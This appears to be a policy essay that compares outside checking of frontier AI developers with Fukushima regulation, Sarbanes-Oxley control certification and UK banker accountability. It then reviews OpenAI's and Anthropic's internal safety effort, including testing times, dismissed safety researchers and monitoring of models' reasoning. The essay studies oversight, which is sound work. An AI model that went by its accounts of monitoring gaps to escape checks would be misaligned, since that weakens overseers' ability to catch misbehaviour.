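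Between March and July 2008, TEPCO engineers applied the research body's opinion to the plant and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The site was about 10 metres above the sea. The company estimated that a sea wall would cost several tens of billions of yen, and it doubted whether the calculation was reliable. In June 2009 it asked the Society which earthquake to assume. In August 2010 it set up a working group on tsunami defences, because the employee coordinating the issue feared that waiting for the Society's answer would cause more delay. The group was still studying the options when the tsunami came.

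NISA had not required a defence against a wave of that height. After new earthquake guidelines in 2006, operators had to recheck their plants and assess tsunamis in their final reports using the latest knowledge. TEPCO made the 2008 calculation during this recheck, so an outside demand prompted the company's most important internal work on tsunamis. But neither NISA nor TEPCO's managers made sure anyone acted on the result.

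Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* quotes the company's defence that it had run the trial voluntarily, using severe assumptions and no reasonable model of where the wave would start. TEPCO also denied that NISA had told it to prepare for larger waves. A timeline TEPCO published in 2011 shows that the company explained its tsunami studies to NISA that March, four days before the disaster.

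### What TEPCO admitted

By 2013 TEPCO had become much more critical of itself. In its reform plan, it conceded that "satisfying laws, standards and guidelines was considered to be sufficient", and that managers and staff tended to think carrying out the regulator's instructions was enough. It also admitted that it had relied too much on the regulators' judgement instead of looking for problems itself.

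The plan gives an example from 2001, when a nuclear plant in Taiwan lost all its power. Japanese regulators told TEPCO to investigate. The company replied that its inspections and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, the regulators accepted this, and the investigation ended. TEPCO had looked at what caused the accident in Taiwan but not at how its own plants would cope without power, and after the regulators accepted its answer, it had no outside reason to do so.

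In 2002 the American regulator ordered nuclear operators to prepare for terrorist attacks that might destroy much of a plant. The required measures closely resembled what TEPCO's staff had to improvise in 2011, when they pumped in water from fire engines and ran instruments from temporary batteries. Japan's regulator, NISA, asked only for tighter security, and TEPCO did no more than that, partly because it failed to notice the American order.

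Frequent outside reviews had limited effect. Before the accident, international and Japanese industry bodies had carried out four peer reviews at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO fixed the faults the reviewers listed, mostly in operations, maintenance and radiation control. But employees found the follow-up work a burden and seemed to concentrate on avoiding findings instead of learning from them. An internal audit department also checked them, so they were almost always under some kind of review.

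The company had created that department after a 2002 scandal over falsified inspection records. Its reforms strengthened compliance, but TEPCO later concluded that they had also encouraged people to put manuals above everything else. The reorganisation that followed removed the function that oversaw reactor safety within the power station. This comes close to a documented loss of internal ownership, though it resulted from TEPCO's own reorganisation, which no inspector had asked for.

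Some of TEPCO's staff stopped at the minimum for a different reason. They feared that acknowledging the need for a new defence would convince the public that the plant was unsafe. Regulators and local communities might then demand excessive measures, opponents might use the admission in court to attack the permit, and the reactors might stay shut for a long time. These employees avoided the subject because they feared the inspector's response, which differs from Robens's explanation that people neglected safety because they left it to the inspector. More inspection could increase that fear unless the regulator treats companies that report new risks better than those that keep quiet.

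TEPCO had reasons to write such a frank plan. Critics had dismissed its 2012 accident report as self-justification, and an outside committee was monitoring the reforms. Blaming the attitudes of "former nuclear power management" also suited the new leadership. TEPCO blamed cost in the plan as well, since managers cared most about keeping the reactors running. A company that only wanted to avoid paying for a sea wall would have behaved in much the same way, whatever it thought of the rules.

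### Onagawa

Another company, Tohoku Electric, ran the Onagawa plant about 120 kilometres to the north. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and had similar reactors and "an identical regulatory regime" (*Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants*, The Japan Times, 2014), but its reactors shut down safely. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) attributes the difference to the companies' safety cultures.

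| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed for the first permit | 3.1 m | About 3 m |
| Height of the site | 10 m | 14.8 m |
| Tsunami estimated with the Society's 2002 method | 5.4–5.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Tsunami in March 2011 | About 13 m | About 13 m |

The two companies assumed almost the same tsunami height, but Tohoku Electric built its plant at nearly five times that height. Two of its engineers, Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), explain in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* that the company preferred a site at an elevation of about 15 metres and asked a committee of nine experts whether this would be safe. The experts warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might produce a higher wave than the better-known tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, but they thought about 15 metres would be enough. When the company planned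 a second reactor in the 1980s, its employees searched the Sendai Plain for traces of the 869 tsunami.

TEPCO, by contrast, lowered the ground at Fukushima from 35 metres above the sea to 10 metres so that it could bring in equipment and pump seawater more easily, according to NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say*. The same article credits Yanosuke Hirai, Tohoku Electric's vice-president from 1960 to 1975, with making safety a priority throughout the company.

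Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant shows that a company can do more than a low regulatory minimum requires. Tohoku Electric consulted outside experts before building the plant and followed their advice. TEPCO also consulted outside experts, but it did so after its own engineers had found a danger, and it did little while waiting for the answer.

But Tohoku Electric was lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the highest level on the tide gauge. Water still got in through one reactor's seawater channel and flooded part of a basement. Sasagawa and Hirata also don't explain why the company first preferred 15 metres, so convenience may have influenced that decision too.

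The coast near Onagawa also had a longer history of large tsunamis, which made the danger easier to see. In 2002 the Society's method produced an estimated wave height of 13.6 metres for Tohoku Electric, whose site was already higher than that. The company therefore never had to choose between building an expensive sea wall and ignoring its own engineers, so nobody knows which it would have done.

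TEPCO's other plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, makes it harder to blame the accident entirely on company culture. The tsunami seriously damaged Daini too, but its staff, who had the same employer and regulator as the staff at Daiichi, brought all the reactors safely under control. TEPCO praised their work but thought the outcome at each plant would probably have been the same if the two workforces had swapped places, because the tsunami left Daiichi in a much worse state.

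### A regulator too weak to rely on

Many people blame the accident more on the regulator than on TEPCO's reliance on it. The regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

The Diet's commission described TEPCO's governance as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility" (quoted by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, 2026, a separate group that reviewed the disaster ten years later). It also found that TEPCO had worked very closely with the regulatory agencies and had great influence over them. In the commission's view, the company deferred to the ministry while using the industry's trade federation to weaken the rules.

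In 1992 the Japanese government asked nuclear operators to prepare for severe accidents but did not legally require it. When officials considered requiring this, the power companies' federation, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed them. TEPCO finished its preparations in 2002 and added nothing important afterwards.

This evidence weakens the idea that TEPCO innocently trusted its regulator. Managers who had lobbied against stricter rules can hardly have believed that the existing ones covered every danger, though the engineers may have. TEPCO found that its design departments would not start work on defences until the civil engineers had given them a tsunami height, and that they did not realise how much this height depended on assumptions about where an earthquake would start. Managers could therefore have influenced the regulatory minimum while people further down the company sincerely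 relied on it.

NISA was strict in some areas. After the 2002 scandal over falsified records, it suspended one reactor for a year, and by April 2003 all of TEPCO's reactors were shut for inspections. Falsification was a clear offence that NISA could punish, but the tsunami danger was uncertain, and NISA left it unresolved for years. Tohoku Electric had also not finished its tsunami check under the 2006 guidelines when the 2011 tsunami struck, so NISA was not giving TEPCO special treatment.

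The failure of outside checking seems a larger cause than TEPCO's reliance on regulatory minimums. An order like the American one of 2002 would probably have given the plant useful equipment even if the company's attitude had stayed the same. Relying on minimums matters most for dangers that even a good regulator has not thought of, and Japan had no other protection against those.

### Who answered for the disaster

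In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ruled in a shareholder lawsuit that four former TEPCO executives must pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The court said they "fundamentally lacked" an awareness of safety and a sense of responsibility, and had put off decisions when they should have acted, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

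The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025)). The court said the long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate action (MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025)). The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

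The only criminal trial also ended without a conviction. AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, in March 2025. According to Newsday, the court too considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable.

The state has also largely escaped liability. The Supreme Court ruled in its favour in June 2022 (CNIC's *News Watch*), and later courts have followed. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court held that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had regulated TEPCO. It ordered the company to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs, who had asked for 2.9 billion (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

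TEPCO's reform plan is more critical than the court rulings, arguing that waterproof battery rooms or backup power might have prevented the worst of the release, and neither required predicting the exact height of a wave. The courts judged whether people had broken the law, which demands less than good engineering does. But if directors can expect to avoid liability for a danger that experts still dispute, they have a personal reason to keep asking for more studies. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much directors should have to pay for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents, and Japanese courts have so far held that TEPCO's directors owe nothing.

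Legislation changed Japan's nuclear rules more than court rulings did. A new and more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, took over in 2012. Operators now have a legal duty to prepare for severe accidents, and the authority can apply new standards to old plants. Operators must also regularly assess how they could make each plant safer than the standards require, and publish the results. This last duty is meant to keep operators from stopping at the minimum, but a company could treat it as another routine report.

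Stricter standards also give operators more reason to cheat. In September 2026, two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned amid a scandal over tampering with earthquake data (Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026)). As with the German banks' loan models, a lot of money can depend on the result of an operator's assessment.

### An equivalent at a frontier developer

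No regulator tells frontier developers how much protection they must build against a given danger. The closest equivalents are the thresholds in a company's own safety framework and the list of dangers that outside testers check for. A developer would be in TEPCO's position if its staff found signs of a danger that none of the accepted tests covered. It might doubt the result, commission an outside study and keep using the model in the meantime, without breaking any of its commitments. An auditor could look for this by checking how long such findings waited for a decision, whether the board heard about them, and whether the company took cheap precautions while it studied the expensive ones.

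TEPCO's engineers knew how to keep water out of a battery room, whereas an AI developer may not know what would make a model safe. Developers have less excuse for waiting, though, because they can restrict a model within hours, while a sea wall takes years to build. They also have no operating licence to lose at present, so they have less reason than TEPCO to fear admitting a new risk. A licensing law could create that fear unless it let developers report a newly discovered danger without automatically having to shut the model down.

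## Laws that make managers answer for their own controls

After the Fukushima accident, Japanese courts had to decide what TEPCO's executives ought to have known. American law tries to settle part of that question in advance for company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, requires the heads of listed companies to sign statements about their accounts and the internal controls behind them. Internal controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as requiring a second employee to approve every large payment.

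### How auditors became a safety net

American listed companies have had a legal duty to keep adequate controls since 1977. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reports that many failed to do so. Investors seldom heard about these failures, because an auditor who checked only the accounts had no duty to look for serious weaknesses in the controls.

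Some managers also left the checking to the auditor. In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to regulate auditors, wrote in *Auditing Standard No. 2* that it was not uncommon for an auditor to find a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors), which managers then corrected before publication. In some cases managers had relied on the auditor to find the errors and propose the right figures. Companies and auditors often worked on the accounts at the same time, and in the year-end rush some companies may have come to treat the auditor as one of their own controls.

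This is close to what people fear from AI testing. But the PCAOB gave no figures, and it had a reason to emphasise the problem because it was defending a new rule. The published accounts in these cases were also correct, because the auditor had caught the error. Investors were at risk when the auditor also missed the error, or when an auditor who had supplied the client's figures became reluctant to question them.

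### Who signs what

Sections 302 and 404 of the Act are in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (Commerce and Trade), and section 906 is in Title 18 (Crimes and Criminal Procedure).

| Section | Who is responsible | What they must state | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | They have read the report, know of nothing materially false or missing, are responsible for the controls and have evaluated them in the past 90 days | Every quarter and year |
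| 404(a) | Management | It is responsible for the controls over financial reporting, and whether they were effective at the end of the year | Every year |
| 404(b) | The outside auditor | Whether management's assessment is right; smaller and newer companies are exempt | Every year |
| 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances | With every report that contains accounts |

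Section 302 makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance, because the signing officers must state that they designed the controls so that important information would reach them. They must also tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about every significant weakness and any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with an important role in the controls.

An officer who knowingly certifies a false report under section 906 faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the certification was willful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. The threat is limited because prosecutors must prove what the officer knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the certification rules, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in connection with its accounting fraud.

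Under section 404, managers have to assess the controls themselves before the auditor can report on their assessment. The Act doesn't tell a company which controls to have. It even lets a company keep poor ones if it discloses them, because Congress expected investors and lenders to react. Coates and Srinivasan cite studies in which companies that disclosed weak controls paid more to borrow and to raise money from shareholders.

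### The auditor cannot be one of the controls

The PCAOB added a rule aimed at managers who relied on the auditor. If an auditor found a material misstatement that the company's controls had missed, the 2004 standard treated this as a strong sign of a material weakness, the most serious kind of control fault. This applied even if managers corrected the accounts immediately. A company with a material weakness can't claim that its controls are effective, and its auditor must state publicly that they are not.

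Companies objected that they would have to argue with auditors about who had found an error first. Several said they would keep the auditors waiting until the accounts were finished. The PCAOB accepted that this could be awkward, but it thought extra checking before the auditors arrived might improve a company's controls. It also allowed a less severe conclusion if managers would have found the error anyway.

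The current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, keeps the rule for errors that the company's controls would have missed. It also requires managers to confirm in writing that they did not base any part of their own assessment on the auditor's procedures. If they refuse, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. A legal memo on FindLaw summarises the principle that management "may not rely on the audit as part of its internal controls".

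In the calculation about a developer and an outside tester, this rule raises F, the developer's loss when the tester catches a flaw. An error that the auditor catches in time doesn't harm investors, but it still embarrasses the company, so managers have a reason to find it first. AI developers face no similar rule. OpenAI could present its quick repair of the weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent as a success. Under a rule like the PCAOB's, OpenAI would also have had to ask whether its own testing should have found them and, if so, tell its board.

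### Small companies with and without an audit of their controls

Small companies provide a useful comparison because Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, applied section 404 to them in stages. Companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands had to comply with both parts from 2004. Smaller companies did not have to comply with either until 2007, when their managers began assessing the controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

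*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line. Coates and Srinivasan report that complying in 2004 raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for a company worth about $135 million. Companies above the line also reported their earnings more cautiously. But overall the Act reduced the market value of small companies, which suggests that investors thought its costs exceeded its benefits.

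Those costs were unusually high because companies were complying for the first time, and the PCAOB relaxed its standard in 2007. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees in a sample of 98 companies rose by a median of 13%, or $219,000, in the year a company lost its exemption. Iliev's comparison also can't separate the effect of the managers' assessment from that of the auditor's check, because in 2004 companies above the line had to do both and those below it did neither.

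Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, used data on small companies from 2003 to 2008 to separate the effect of managers' reports on their controls from the effect of audits of those controls. Companies disclosed many more material weaknesses when they had their first audit of controls, but disclosures rose by a similar amount at exempt companies when managers wrote their first report without one. Audit fees more than doubled for companies that had to have the new audit in 2004 and then stayed high, while fees at exempt companies grew by about 10% a year. Managers who had to report on their own controls apparently disclosed about as many new problems without an auditor checking as with one.

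*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) covers companies worth less than $150 million. After managers at companies exempt from audits of their controls began reporting on them, the likelihood of a material misstatement fell more at those companies than at slightly larger ones whose controls were already audited.

However, auditors do catch some false reports. According to freewritings.law (2018), Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) sampled 5,302 exempt companies in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* and estimated that 9.3% of those that reported effective controls did so wrongly. They estimated that an auditor's check would reduce this to 5.8%, so more than half of the false reports would remain.

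From 2007 to 2014 the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees. But some companies hid poor controls and failed to fix them, which Ge and colleagues estimate cost $719 million in lower operating performance. Hiding the problem also delayed a $935 million fall in share values, so some investors paid too much. These losses fell on the shareholders of a few exempt companies, though all of the companies saved on fees. The figures depend on identifying companies that probably misreported, since outsiders can't directly observe whether a company's controls work.

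Auditors' opinions on controls can also be falsely reassuring. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given favourable opinions on the controls at 66% of these companies, and revised those opinions only after the problem became public.

Jenny McCallen and three other professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found even less benefit from the auditor's check. They studied companies whose publicly held shares were worth between $25 million and $125 million, using data from 2004 to 2015. Companies required to have their controls audited paid about 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher general running costs, but their accounts were no more reliable.

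The difference in running costs between the two groups shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to its earlier level from 2011, after regulators had begun pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly. Companies therefore seem to have spent more on their own controls when outsiders looked harder, as one would expect if outside testing complements internal controls rather than crowding them out. Running costs are a crude measure of spending on controls, and companies probably spent some of the extra money answering auditors' questions.

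In 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the internal control audit. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, compared these companies with others just above the limit and found no sign that the exempted companies' controls or accounts got worse. This is evidence against the view that managers maintain their controls only because an auditor checks them.

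### Whether a signature is enough

Exempt companies still had to hire an outside auditor to check their accounts, and were excused only from the audit of their controls. For small companies, the evidence favours this cheaper combination, in which managers assess the controls and an outsider checks the accounts. It doesn't show that managers would be as careful if no outsider checked anything.

The comparisons also can't show how much the criminal penalties added, because every listed company faced them. Coates and Srinivasan found mixed evidence on whether investors cared about the executives' certificates. They concluded that accounts had apparently become more reliable after the Act but that research had not clearly established why.

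Requiring managers to prove that they have good controls can also produce shallow work. Cunningham (2025), a law professor, told Congress that companies had come to design controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness". Coates and Srinivasan cite interviews in which company directors worried that attention to compliance was displacing proper risk management.

### Named managers in British banks

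Sarbanes-Oxley mostly concerns financial reporting, but Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers personally responsible for how a bank is run. The parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines model had proposed such a system, and the regime took effect for banks in March 2016.

A regulator must approve a bank's senior managers before they start the job. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that gaps are easy to see. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The bank must also certify every year that less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them.

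The regime can hold managers responsible when they rely on another organisation. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by SABIS, a supplier in the same corporate group, and many customers could not use them. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that SABIS was ready. SABIS was a supplier rather than an outside checker, but an executive at a frontier developer who accepted a tester's brief report without asking what it had left out could be in a similar position.

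There is little independent evidence that the regime has made bankers more careful. In the Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell a regulator that its rules are working. Regulators have also punished very few senior managers under the regime.

### Provision 29

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to many companies listed in London, is similar to section 404(a). For financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, the board has to review the company's controls at least once a year and declare in the annual report whether the most important ones were effective on the last day of the year. It must also describe any that were not and what the company is doing about them.

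The declaration is broader than its American counterpart because it covers operations and legal compliance as well as accounts, but it is also much weaker. The whole board makes it instead of two named officers, no outside auditor has to check it, and a company may depart from the provision if it explains why. Each board also decides which controls are important enough to include.

Most companies will publish their first declarations in 2027, so it is too early to know whether they make boards examine controls more closely. Each declaration also covers only a single day, so a board could declare a control effective even if it failed in June and worked again by the end of December. That would be a serious gap at a frontier developer, which may release several models in a year.

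### What an AI executive could certify

A law could require the chief executive and the head of safety at a frontier developer to sign a similar certificate. They might do so before each major release, and every quarter for models that the company uses only internally. They would certify that:

- they have read the company's risk assessment and know of nothing important that is false or missing
- they are responsible for the company's safety controls, which bring test results, incidents and employees' objections to their attention
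- the company's own staff have checked that the controls work, without using an outside tester's results as part of the basis
- they have told the board and the outside evaluators about every serious weakness they know of

The ban on using outside results would do the most to prevent crowding out. If a developer had cancelled its own biology tests because AISI was running similar ones, its executives could not honestly sign off on its controls. They could still act on whatever AISI found. But the ban would also stop a developer from leaving a test to an outsider who does it better, so the law might need exceptions, such as for tests that depend on classified information.

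No frontier developer appears to have its executives sign a statement like this, with personal penalties if it is false. The closest attempt to require one was California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, sign a yearly statement of compliance. An earlier version would have made a false statement perjury, but legislators replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The later laws in California and Illinois don't require executives to certify compliance personally, and the EU's code doesn't either.

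Sarbanes-Oxley already applies to AI in a limited way. The heads of Meta and of Alphabet, which owns Google, certify that they know of no material falsehood in their companies' annual reports, including any statements about AI. But "material" means important to investors, and the law does not require the executives to assess whether their companies could stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Certifying without an agreed standard

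A finance chief who certifies a company's accounts has detailed accounting rules and a widely used framework for judging controls. Even so, when the PCAOB wrote its 2004 standard, most people who commented on its definitions objected that errors too small or too unlikely could count as significant weaknesses. Frontier AI has no agreed rules. Nobody has settled how much risk of helping a terrorist is acceptable, or how hard a tester must try to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that a model lacks it.

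If a law made executives certify that a model was safe, careful executives might refuse, and others might add so many qualifications that the certificate meant little. If they had to certify only that the company had followed its own safety framework, the law would reward companies for writing vague frameworks, as SB 53 does.

Executives could also sign truthfully and still miss the danger. Coates and Srinivasan note that Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. A clean report covers a bank's accounts and the controls over them, not the wisdom of its investments. A developer might likewise run every test in its framework and miss a problem that none of them could have detected.

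False certificates would be harder to expose in AI than in accounting. When a company corrects its accounts, investors can see that the earlier certificate was wrong, but a dangerous flaw in a model may never cause an accident that reveals it. Outside evaluators could expose some of the errors. If the PCAOB's rule about errors that auditors catch were extended to AI, people would need to agree only that a particular fault was serious and that the developer's own controls would have missed it, not on the model's total risk. METR and Redwood Research's discovery that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs would be a fairly clear example.

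But copying this rule while outside testing remains voluntary could backfire. A large listed company needs an audit, and if it restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. A frontier developer that faced public criticism of its controls after every serious finding could invite fewer evaluators or show them less. It might also make them wait until it had finished its own tests, as companies threatened to do with auditors in 2004. That would leave less time before launch to fix any problems the evaluators found.

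## Did developers' internal safety effort change as outside testing grew?

No frontier developer regularly publishes how many people work on safety, how much computing power those people get or how long the company tests each model. The evidence on internal effort comes from announcements, leaks and safety frameworks, and most of the figures are the companies' own. By contrast, researchers could study the effect of accounting audits because listed companies have to report on their controls.

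The available evidence doesn't show that developers' internal safety effort began to fall when outside testing started. OpenAI closed safety teams and shortened its tests, but other causes explain this better than outside testing does. Anthropic moved staff into safety work soon after it gave outside evaluators access. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed too little to determine whether their internal effort changed.

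| Year | Outside testing | Signs of internal effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR runs early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude; Britain sets up AISI | OpenAI forms its Superalignment team; Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| 2024 | AISI starts testing models before release; Anthropic and OpenAI sign agreements with the American centre | OpenAI closes two safety teams and creates a board safety committee; 16 companies promise frameworks |
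| 2025 | AISI has tested more than 30 models by October | OpenAI reportedly cuts testing from months to days; 12 companies have frameworks by December |
| 2026 | Evaluators start work inside Anthropic and OpenAI; Google and xAI have agreements with the American centre by May | OpenAI extends its monitoring and dismisses three safety researchers; Anthropic postpones training and moves over 100 staff to safety projects |

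The British government's own total of more than 30 models is not broken down by year or company. Outside testing also became shallower in some ways as it spread. In July 2026, some remote testers said they now got days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection that limited how many questions they could send, so they reached the limit before finishing a large test. Embedded evaluators, however, saw far more than anyone had in 2023.

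### OpenAI

OpenAI made the most specific promise about resources. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, which would study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. By the time of the report, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

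Within weeks OpenAI created a board committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards, Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported. A committee of directors can review safety research but can't do the research the team had been doing. In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage, who now campaigns for independent audits, said limits on publishing were one reason he left.

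At OpenAI, too, most safety-focused leaders had left or moved to other work by 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former senior employee was most alarmed by the reassignment of Aleksander Mądry, who had run the team that tested for catastrophic risks, because he had at one point been the only safety leader with any real power. OpenAI closed a smaller team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Joshua Achiam as its former head.

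Outside testing is unlikely to have caused the closures of 2024. AISI was a few months old when the Superalignment team broke up, and nobody outside OpenAI was doing similar research on its behalf. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, blamed the company's priorities and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Staff may also continue a closed team's work elsewhere in the company. By 2025 OpenAI had a programme for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

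The reports of shortened testing are better evidence that effort fell. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its own staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that they were given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so the amount of testing may have fallen less than the number of days. But automation doesn't help with dangers that people notice only after using a model for weeks.

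OpenAI reportedly cut the time for both its own testing and outside testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and a race to release would shorten both. If OpenAI had been leaving the work to outsiders, it would have had a reason to give them more time.

Some of OpenAI's internal expertise came from outside testers. Korbak and colleagues mention that Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025 to help run the safety cases programme. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Both trained in outside testing before doing internal work, though a testing body can also weaken a developer's internal work by recruiting its staff.

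### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed both of them and Tomek Korbak around the end of September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports each side's account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three safety researchers it fired had handled information, but it gave no details and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

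The three give different reasons:

- Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him, in a conversation and never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.
- Wang says the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
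- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch misbehaviour. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also deny leaking a story to *The Information* about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. In their letter they mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

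No public evidence settles who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't disclose, and the former employees have an obvious interest in their own version. The three accounts also have different implications for outside testing, and Wang's is unrelated to it. If Korbak's is accurate, OpenAI lost a safety researcher because of friction over an outside investigation, and colleagues may now avoid work that involves evaluators. Internal effort would then fall because helping evaluators had become risky for staff, not because anyone was relying on evaluators to do the work. Robens did not consider this possibility, and the remedy for it is clear rules about what employees may tell evaluators rather than fewer evaluators.

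The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and in November it named METR as one of four embedded evaluators. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people work on safety or whether it replaced the three, so it is unclear how much capacity it lost.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, two months before AISI existed. At Anthropic, formal internal commitments therefore came before government testing.

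In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and, as Time magazine reported, dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards would be adequate. The new version introduced regular risk reports, some of which outside experts would review. Anthropic therefore gave up a firm promise as it invited outsiders to check its reasoning, which resembles crowding out, but its stated reason was that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. The risk reports also take a great deal of internal work, and METR could criticise two of them in detail only because Anthropic had written them.

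After the summer's incidents, Anthropic temporarily changed the pace of its development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing".

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that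 he wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

These are Anthropic's own figures. A hundred people is a substantial group, but Anthropic has thousands of employees. The company did not publish a baseline, so outsiders don't know how many employees already worked on safety. They also don't know how long the new arrivals will stay.

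The delay is also small compared with the acceleration it responds to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, safety staff now have 52 weeks to prepare for an improvement that used to take 104, and a six-week delay gives them 58. AI has presumably sped up safety research too, but the published evidence doesn't show whether that research has kept up.

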